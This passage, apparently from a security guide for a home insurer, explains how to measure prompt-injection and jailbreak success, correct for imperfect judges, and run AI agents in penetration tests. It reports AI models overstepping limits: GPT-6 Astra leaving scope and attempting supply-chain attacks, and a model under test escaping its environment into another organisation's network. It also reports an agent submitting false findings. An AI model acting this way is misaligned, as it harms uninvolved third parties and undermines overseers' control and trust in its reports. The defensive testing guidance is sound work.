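| Attempts | Each email is one attempt, and the testers send each attack text 100 times | Counting an attack text as one success if any of its 100 emails works |
| Model version | The exact version that will run at launch | The provider replacing the model halfway through the test |
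| Settings | The live instructions, tools, filters and level of randomness | Turning the filters off for the test |
| Judge | A program that searches outgoing mail for the invented landlords' details | A judge that misses leaks or flags harmless replies |

A model's measured failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts. Participants looked at the results and chose 67,634 attempts to submit for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted.

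The organisers calculated the rates per attempt, and they ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Those rates don't measure the insurer's risk of a break-in. Participants could see the conversation before they attacked and knew which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker seldom would. They also chose which models to attack, so some models may have faced more skilled people than others.

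Chouldechova and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and picked the most promising, while the second generated only one reply. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better.

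They then tried a much simpler attack on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They asked it each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times, without any jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, also with about 50 tries per question. The two studies used different judges, but most of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

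Some of those questions weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model could be counted as failing for giving an answer that broke no sensible policy.

An average success rate can hide differences between an attacker's goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an average success rate of 57% for five attacks on an agent. One attack only made the agent send a harmless email. Another made it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The rate for stealing data was low, but an insurer would care far more about data theft than about the harmless email, so it should ask for a separate rate for each goal.

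### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and no try affects another. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

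Anyone can email the insurer's sales team. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, a rival broker who sends 500 hostile emails has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The same rate would worry the insurer much less if the attacker could try only twice a year. The insurer can reduce its risk without changing the model, for example by blocking a sender after ten suspicious messages. That would cut the broker's chance to 1%, although a broker with more addresses could keep trying.

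Real attempts often aren't independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. A prompt injection worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt, and 78.6% of the time when the attacker had 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and almost 100% long before the 200th. Similarly, when CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%.

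The likely explanation is that some attacks work easily and others hardly ever do. Suppose the insurer's testers have 100 attack texts. If 20 of them always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% on the first try and still 20% after ten. If each text works one time in five, the rate also starts at 20%, but it reaches 89% after ten tries. The testers can tell these cases apart only if they repeat each text and record its results separately.

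Attempts can also fail to be independent in other ways. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account gets blocked will do worse. If the developer has set the model's randomness very low, repeating an identical message may produce nearly the same reply every time, so testers would learn more from varying the wording.

### When no attack succeeds

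Suppose testers send 300 hostile emails and none causes a leak. The attack's true success rate may still be above zero, because an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. In general, after n independent tries with no success, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. This bound approximates the success rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n failures in a row, equals 5%.

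That gives an upper limit of 6% after 50 clean tries, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. Even with a limit of 1%, an attacker with 100 tries could still have a 63% chance of success. To be confident that a broker with 500 emails had less than a 5% chance of success, the insurer would need about 29,000 clean tries. At 5,000 queries a day, that would take six days for a single attack text. Restricting the lookup tool to the selected customer's record would be quicker and protect against more attacks.

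The same arithmetic applies to retests. If an attack worked 1% of the time before a fix, 100 failed attempts afterwards are weak evidence that the fix worked, because all 100 would fail 37% of the time even if the fix did nothing.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine configurations of defences against an AI agent that made more than 20,000 attacks, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks, an unusually long run without a failure. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.02%, but this is only a rough guide because each attack drew on the results of earlier ones.

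The rule also doesn't account for attacks that nobody tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. A security researcher, Johann Rehberger, then wrote an attack aimed at the product and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries.

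If the firm's 720 runs were independent, they give an upper limit of 0.4% on the failure rate. But ten runs of one scenario tend to have similar results, so it may be fairer to count only the 72 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 4%. Either limit could be right for scenarios like those 72, but Rehberger's attack was different from them.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Testers need a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. A short program can search outgoing emails for an invented landlord's address and will rarely be wrong. Deciding whether the assistant promised cover that a policy excludes is harder. The insurer's claims specialist could judge 50 such replies in a morning but not 5,000, so testers often use a second language model as the judge.

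A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

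true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of the sales assistant's replies. The corrected failure rate is 0.02 divided by 0.87, or 2.3%, so about 23 of every 1,000 replies would be real failures. The judge would catch 21 of them and wrongly flag 29 of the 977 acceptable replies, so more than half of its 50 flags would be false alarms.

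The same judge would flag 3% of a perfect assistant's replies. If it flags fewer than 3% of the replies in a test, the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms could account for everything it flagged. The testers then need a better judge or a person to read the flagged replies.

To estimate the judge's accuracy, the claims specialist labels a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the sample has 100 real failures and 100 acceptable replies, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from zero to about 6% for the insurer's 2.3%. With 1,000 acceptable replies instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 0.4% and 4.4%. The extra acceptable replies help because nearly all of the assistant's replies are acceptable, so a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot.

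False alarms inflate the measured failure rate more when attackers get many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies, and the testers count an attack as successful once the judge flags any of 100 tries, a safe assistant will appear to fail 95% of the time.

An automated judge's errors can change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people labelled 6,642 replies that one such judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with it in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 tries at each request. On one of the study's four models, it had the highest success rate of any attack before a correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

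Four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The sample was hard because it left out every reply that the first judge had passed, including most plain refusals, so these judges would probably score better on ordinary transcripts. Taking a vote among several judges may not solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong.

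A judge's errors can also favor one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge tends to miss failures in the first system and raise false alarms about the second, it can report failure rates of 46% and 60%, respectively. The insurer should therefore check the judge separately on each model it compares. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise advises against using one shared check by default.

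### How PyRIT and garak run tests

Automated tools can send one attack text 300 times overnight, so testers don't have to do it by hand. Two free examples are PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft, and garak, a scanner from Nvidia.

Both tools start with a collection of prompts. PyRIT can change their form with converters, for example by encoding them, and can use a model to generate variations. It then sends each prompt to the system under test. Some of its attack strategies run over several turns, with a second model generating each new prompt based on the previous replies. Scorers then classify each reply as a failure or not. Microsoft's team finds that model-based scorers work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

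In garak, "probes" produce the attempts, "generators" connect the tool to the model, and "detectors" score the replies. The tool repeats prompts and reports how often each probe succeeded. It is useful for quickly checking a model against many known kinds of attack.

Neither tool comes configured for the insurer's assistant, so the testers have to connect it to the sales mailbox, write attacks that ask for landlords' records, and supply a scorer that detects a leak.

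Many successful attacks may also be variations of only a few. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may repeat the same attack. The competition's organisers removed only exact copies, so a reworded attack still counted as a new one. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring how many distinct weaknesses a tool finds in a given time, how much they differ from known attacks and whether they can be reproduced. If 900 of the insurer's 1,000 successful emails imitate a message from the IT department, its engineers have one main problem to solve.

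### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on different models. It is useful for comparing versions, but running one isn't red teaming, as Microsoft's team also argues, because it checks for failures somebody has already thought of. It also becomes less useful as developers learn to pass it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, meaning they scored so high that the tests could show little further improvement.

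*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed attacks with attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, against either fixed attacks or automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

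The team attacked each defence with methods that repeatedly propose an attack, test it and keep what helped. Some of these methods trained a model to write attacks, and others had a model repeatedly alter the most promising ones. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

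The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that used extra instructions to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections, did better than most, but adaptive attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

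These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see a filter's confidence score for their attacks. The study shows that determined attackers can break the defences, but it doesn't show that the insurer's rival could do so in an afternoon. The study also says that filters can still be useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

CAISI's experiment was smaller, but it tested new attacks on different office tasks from the ones used to develop them. Its staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write the attacks for an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems.

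Newer models are harder to break, but adaptive attacks still work better than fixed ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested both models on 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models voting on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks and stopped almost all that used a fixed disguise, so most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

An adaptive success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also tested MetaSecAlign and PIGuard against attacks that revised themselves after each result. Its highest reported rate for a group of strong defences that includes those two is 50%, well below Nasr and colleagues' figures for both. The setups differed, so the results could both be right. A supplier who gives the insurer an adaptive rate should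 also say how many tries the attacker had, what feedback it received and how long the testers spent.

The insurer could run a fixed set of attacks every time the assistant changes, because that is cheap and the results can be compared across versions. It should pay for adaptive testing before launch and after any major change, such as a new model or a tool that can move money.

### Human testers and automated ones

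Two large studies seem to give conflicting results on whether people or programs are better at attacking models. In Nasr and colleagues' study, automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of scenarios and defences, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that automated approaches solved 69.5% of challenges and manual ones 47.6%.

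Mulla and colleagues work at Dreadnode, which runs a website where people practise attacking AI systems. They studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Fewer than 2% of attempts worked, but users who kept trying solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. The researchers used rules, a trained classifier and language models to identify which users had automated their attacks.

The studies count success differently. In the competition, only one person out of hundreds had to succeed, whereas Dreadnode's figures describe how individual users did on each challenge. Dreadnode's users also chose their own methods, and those who could write a program to attack a model may have been more skilled to begin with, so automation may not have caused the whole difference. More than half of the "automated" cases also included some manual work. When manual users did succeed, they were often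 faster, by about five times on some challenges.

Human testers are particularly good at noticing problems that nobody told them to look for. An automated scorer that checks 10,000 replies for leaked addresses can miss one in which the assistant cheerfully offers a discount to a landlord whose tenant has just died in a fire. Microsoft's team also relies on people to decide which risks matter, combine weaknesses in different parts of a system, and judge how a reply would come across in another culture.

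But automated attackers are improving. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models, because it found that existing red-teaming methods couldn't keep up. The result from Nasr and colleagues' competition is more than a year old, and a newer automated attacker might come closer to matching the human participants.

The insurer can use both. A tester who finds a new trick can have PyRIT send it 300 times overnight, with variations, and know by morning roughly how often it works. The testers then add the trick to the fixed set for the next release. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. If the insurer is comparing two models, its testers should therefore attack the more robust one first, then try the successful attacks on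 the other.

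## Using AI agents to carry out the tests

Testing firms now give AI models standard penetration-testing tools and have them attack servers, websites and whole networks. These agents use the result of each action to choose the next. A scanner might list an exposed file and stop, but an agent can open the file, find a password in it and check what it gives access to.

*Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, an article by the US testing firm TrustedSec, explains that the model does the reasoning, using tools and memory supplied by the surrounding software. How a firm sets up the agent determines what it can reach. Changing any of these can change the result, so a buyer can learn little from a product's name about how it will perform on a particular network.

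### What testing firms use AI for

CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, published in March 2026, found that 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for vulnerability scanning. It drew on 62 providers in 19 countries, according to Packetlabs' *CREST Reports on AI in Cybersecurity Assessments*.

In November CREST published a second study, on threat-led penetration testing. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 81% of the 26 providers surveyed, or about 21 firms, used AI beyond experimentation. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 62% to 91% even if CREST had picked the providers at random, and firms that use AI may have been more likely to respond.

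Much of this use is desk work, most often reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. Some providers also use AI to imitate particular attackers, and 86% of those say it has made the imitation more accurate and realistic, though they are rating their own service. According to the study, a model may also fall back on generic patterns that make one criminal gang look much like another. A bank that has paid for ten weeks of research into its likely attackers would then get less benefit from that research.

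Clients are buying AI testing too. In a survey of 500 leaders by Intruder, which sells security testing software, 55% said they used AI penetration testing. Their main worries were data privacy and the safety of live systems, according to The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026).

The public versions of leading models often refuse to help with hacking. This can leave a gap in a test, because an attack the agent refuses to try might still work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security users a version with fewer refusals and still monitors how they use it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). IBM, TrustedSec and SpecterOps all moved to use Daybreak models in October and November 2026. A client of any of these firms should still ask which model will work on its test, and what the testers will do by hand if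 it refuses.

### Rapid7's agents, from scoping to report

*Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* (2026), from the US security company Rapid7, describes a system that the company's red team built over the previous year. The team based the design on its testers' own to-do lists, which showed the tasks that recur and what makes testers return to an earlier step. An agent called the orchestrator checks progress and assigns each task to a specialist agent, but does no testing itself.

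The table shows how such a system might test the home insurer's customer website.

| Step | What the agents do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Track separate parts of the site, such as the login page and the quote form | Decide what is in and out of bounds |
| Listing what is there | Find pages, input fields and services, using simple scripts for routine checks | Choose which routes matter to the business |
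| Reviewing the code | Trace how a customer's input travels through the program | Judge whether a suspected flaw is a real one |
| Testing the running site | Propose an attack and, if a tester agrees, carry it out | Approve or refuse every attack |
| Reporting | Write up the findings in a standard format | Interpret the risk and decide what to escalate |

Rapid7 divides the scope because an agent that received a complex application all at once produced shallow and scattered results. Each part goes through every step separately. Work can also return to an earlier step. If the code review finds a page missing from the list, the orchestrator sends it back to the listing stage.

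Before any attack on the running site, the system checks that the target is within the agreed scope. If it isn't, the agents report what they found and do not attack it. The system then classes the attack as destructive, non-destructive or ambiguous. The design requires a person's approval only for destructive and ambiguous attacks, but at present a tester approves every attack. Rapid7 plans to let agents carry out low-risk, read-only actions without approval in some settings, with more freedom in an internal laboratory than on a client's network.

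Human approval can fail with testing agents, as Microsoft's red team found it does with ordinary agents. A tester who gets 300 requests a day may start approving them without thinking, so there should be few enough to consider properly.

The account is good evidence of how a firm can place its controls, but weaker evidence of how well the agents test. Rapid7's red team describes itself as an internal security team, so it can often read the source code of what it tests, which an outside firm may not be able to do. The team also tried the system with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and calls the results "exceptional", but gives no count of flaws found, flaws missed or false alarms.

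### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, provides those counts for a different system. People and AI agents tested the same live university network of about 8,000 computers. The ten professionals were each paid $2,000 and started with an ordinary student's permissions. They had four days of access and up to ten hours of active work.

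The team also tested six existing agents and one of its own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent hands tasks to as many sub-agents as it needs, and a separate module checks findings before submitting them. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

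Each valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and for the harm it could do. These are some of the results:

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
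| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The scoring gives more weight to the difficulty of an attack than most clients would. But the mixed version also came second on severity alone, behind a professional who came fourth in the overall ranking of people and agents.

The agents' reports were false far more often. The professionals submitted 71 findings, of which two were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which seven were invalid, despite a module meant to catch such mistakes. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had replied with a code that normally means success, but it was only sending the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

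ARTEMIS also missed vulnerabilities because it worked without a screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS looked up known problems with that product, reported some minor ones and moved on. On another server, the same limitation helped. The professionals gave up because modern browsers would not load the server's outdated web page, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in.

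The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising a promising lead than carrying out an attack. An experienced tester could therefore help considerably by reading the agent's notes each evening and suggesting where to look next.

Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5, and five of its 11 findings were false. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the professional. Neither figure includes the researcher who watched the agent at all times or the university employee who monitored the network. However, the $60 is based on a tester's salary, and firms charge clients much more. The insurer, for example, pays £1,600 for an eight-hour day, or £200 an hour.

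The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study measures how well agents find weaknesses, not whether they can avoid detection. The study is also small, and the models it used are now well over a year old.

### Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published results for newer models on 1 December 2026. Its test network, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI's earlier test networks contained a weak route that the designers had planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route.

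*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate directories for the corporate, management and research systems, and protective software on its computers. The models started with a network connection but no login. Their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and nobody told them how.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
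|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what a testing firm should expect. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, but even that rate would be remarkable on a network that AISI had expected to remain difficult for much longer.

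Zorz reports that the models formed theories about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only running through a list of known attacks. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks.

Several conditions made the models' task easier:

- AISI turned off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work.
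- Nobody was defending the network. The protective software ran automatically, but no analyst read its alerts or responded to them.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones. They could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones, so they began with something close to assumed breach.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers had no updates from September 2026 or later.

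The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real employees. That gave the models less to search but removed some common ways to break in, such as a deceptive email or a forgotten cloud account.

Zero Energy is therefore stronger evidence about penetration tests, in which nobody has to hide, than about red-team engagements. Results from Irregular, a firm that measures models' hacking abilities, point the same way. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack among the smaller challenges, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% in the challenges on evading defences, compared with 51% for the older model.

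Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra failed against "fully hardened" targets, although the same model solved Zero Energy. Irregular and AISI may have set different standards for hardening. AISI describes its result as a minimum because a larger budget or a human partner could help a model do better.

The $168 covers only the use of the model. Three testers would cost the insurer £24,000 for a week, but a firm that used an agent instead would still have to set it up, supervise it and check its findings. The firm would also want to be sure that the agent stopped where it was told to.

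### TrustedSec's "volume of fire"

TrustedSec attributes the success of such agents to "volume of fire", meaning the number and variety of attempts an agent can make, including follow-ups that it adapts to earlier results. Most of the tools are ones that testers have used for years, but a model can keep investigating each odd result for hours at little cost.

That matters because many companies have old websites and internal tools that no one has ever examined for long. Attackers had good reason to ignore them, since a flaw in one insurer's caravan-quote form gives access only to that insurer, while a flaw in a popular product might give access to thousands of companies. TrustedSec argues that "limited attacker attention was never a control", and agents now let attackers examine these neglected systems with little effort.

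Longer runs don't guarantee a better test, though. An agent can spend a night and a lot of money on a false lead, or keep repeating a mistaken assumption. Some flaws also depend on how the business works. To discover whether one customer can open another's claim, an agent needs two customer accounts and an explanation of what each should be able to see. A buyer should ask which parts of the system the agent tested and which accounts it used, because a description like "72 hours of autonomous testing" doesn't include either.

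All these attempts leave traces. TrustedSec cites a Google investigation of real intrusions in which criminals used ARTEX, one of these agent frameworks. In one intrusion, an attempt to take control of a web server produced hundreds of logged events. An operator can make an agent leave fewer traces, but only by giving up some of its speed and range.

Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, similarly describes the flaws that attackers' agents find as unsophisticated and well understood. Whitehouse worries that the speed and scale of the attacks could overwhelm organisations whose response is disorganised.

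The difference in networks explains why this seems at odds with AISI's account of original research. Zero Energy's designers had removed the easy routes, so the models had to find new ones. An agent doesn't need new routes inside a firm that keeps its passwords in spreadsheets. For most companies, the sensible response to both accounts is to close the easy routes first, and an agent is a cheap way to look for them.

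TrustedSec sells testing by experienced people and now uses OpenAI's models, so it has a commercial interest in both sides of the argument. It still draws a useful distinction between the number of attempts and the quality of the evidence.

### When an agent leaves the scope

The client's permission covers only the systems in the rules of engagement, but an agent pursuing its objective may find an easier route through other systems. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests of the model revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring. This could also happen in commercial work if, for example, the insurer's website uses a free software component and an agent gets in by tampering with it. The component belongs to volunteers who haven't agreed to the test, and tampering with it would affect everyone else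 who uses it.

A more serious case in July 2026 involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes how a model under test found new vulnerabilities, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

No agent left the agreed scope in the ARTEMIS study, but the researchers were watching throughout and could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its computer or cutting its connection. A commercial test should have the same arrangements.

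As with the sales assistant, ordinary software should enforce the limits, here by blocking every connection to an address that isn't on the list. A password found on a permitted server may still give access to a supplier's service through a permitted address, so a tester should approve the first use of any password the agent finds.

The agent is also open to indirect prompt injection from the systems it attacks. A real intruder who succeeded would control a program that holds the insurer's passwords and has permission to attack its network. TrustedSec warns that running one of these frameworks gives attackers new ways in, and Rapid7 learned while building its system how a hostile instruction can spread from one agent to the next. The testing firm should run the agent on a separate machine, with accounts that expire when the test ends.

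### Invented findings and leaked data

Suppose an agent sends the insurer 40 findings and a third are false, as in the ARTEMIS study. If the insurer's engineers spend three hours on each false finding, they will lose about a week of one person's time, and they may start to doubt the other findings. The testing firm should reproduce each finding before the client sees it, where possible with a simple program instead of a second model. For the false login, the program could try to open a page that only a logged-in user can see.

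Data leakage is harder to prevent because, if the model runs on an outside provider's computers, whatever the agent reads goes to that provider. The agent can't open a claims file to check for confidential material, such as a customer's medical report, without sending the contents to the provider.

Pogorelec reports that 92% of respondents in CREST's November study said that sending client information to an outside or cloud-based AI service requires the client's explicit approval. Clients should ask any AI tester about data storage and access, and when an agent runs the tests, those questions apply to everything on the network that it might open. Clients also need to know whether the provider trains models on the data.

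The insurer can reduce the risk by using ordinary software to block the agent from folders that hold claims, or by replacing names and account numbers before the text reaches the model. The testers could also run an open model on their own computers. It would probably be less capable, but the insurer might reasonably prefer it for searching thousands of medical reports.

### What happens while the agent waits

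Testing firms rarely let agents act alone. In CREST's November study, none of the eleven providers that test under regulators' schemes and answered a question about this allows AI to perform testing activities autonomously. One provider of commercial tests does. The sample is small, so other regulated providers may already allow it. Respondents also agreed less about autonomous actions than about data. Only 62% picked autonomous actions as something that clearly requires the client's explicit approval, perhaps because hardly any of them allow such actions.

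Pogorelec reports the study's warning that human approval during a red-team engagement can delay the simulated attack and so affect the assessment of how well an organisation detects and responds to it.

Suppose an agent needs 12 hours of work to reach the insurer's payments system. It also asks for approval 40 times and waits half an hour on average, which adds 20 hours. The analysts recognise the attack after 24 hours and shut it down, and the insurer concludes that they stopped it in time. Without the waiting, the agent would have reached the system 12 hours before they noticed. The comparison isn't exact, because a faster attack would also have set off alerts sooner, but the insurer could easily overestimate its ability to stop a real attack.

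Delays can also make the defenders look worse. Some detection rules fire when one account does many things within a few minutes. An agent that pauses after every step may stay under the limit by accident. The insurer will then blame its monitoring for missing an attack that a real agent would have carried out much more noisily.

CREST recommends that testers record changes to the conditions of a test and consider how those changes affect the conclusions. To do this, testers can log when the agent made each request and when somebody answered it, then report the total time with and without the waiting. They can shorten the waits by approving a class of harmless actions in advance and by having someone on shift at night. Penetration testers don't need to do any of this, because they aren't measuring the defenders' speed and a delay only makes the test longer.

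### CREST's accreditation

On 28 July 2026 CREST launched an accreditation for firms that use AI in penetration testing. The accreditation is an optional addition to CREST's existing penetration testing standard, and an independent assessor checks how responsibly a firm governs its use of AI. CREST can act on a breach through its usual complaints and disciplinary process, which it couldn't do under a voluntary pledge, according to *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026).

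The first ten firms received CREST's accreditation for AI-enabled pentesting by 3 September. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. IBM, Rapid7, SpecterOps and TrustedSec were not among them, but the accreditation is voluntary and the list was put together in only five weeks.

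The accreditation is a reasonable sign that a firm has thought about data and oversight. It concerns responsible use, so it doesn't show that the firm's agents find more flaws or report fewer false ones. To judge their performance, the insurer could ask how many of the agents' findings the firm's testers rejected in its last few engagements, which a firm that checks its agents' work should be able to answer.

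### The insurer's rules for a testing agent

If the insurer allows an agent in its next penetration test, it can add a page like this to the rules of engagement:

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the listed servers, up to an agreed speed | The agent | The work is repetitive, and software can enforce the speed limit |
| Try a known flaw on a staging copy | The agent | A mistake there harms no customer |
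| Use a password it has found | A tester | The password may open a system outside the scope |
| Change anything on a live system | A tester, after telling the insurer's contact | A mistake could delay a claim |
| Email or phone an employee | A tester makes the contact | A convincing fake message or cloned voice could distress someone |
| Open live claims files | Nobody | The contents would go to the model's provider |

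The insurer can relax these rules as it gains experience. Suppose the agent asks to use 200 passwords and the testers find no reason to refuse any of them. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.5% of such requests could still be ones they should refuse. That might be acceptable on a staging copy, where the worst outcome is a broken test system. On the live network, one of those passwords could belong to a supplier, so the insurer should keep requiring the tester's approval.

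## Reporting, rating and fixing what was found

A test improves security only if somebody acts on the results. At the home insurer, the board needs a page on what the testers could have done to the business. The analysts need enough detail to find the attack in their own records, and the engineers need to know what to change first.

### What a useful report contains

The main part of a red-team report is the attack narrative, which explains how the testers got from a claims handler's laptop to the payment approval screen. It should include failed attempts, because they show which defences worked.

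The testers' log lets the analysts check that story. Part of the log from the insurer's engagement might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Computer and account used | Action | What the analysts can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3, 14:00 | Claims handler's laptop and account | Copied the list of accounts | Thousands of directory requests from one laptop |
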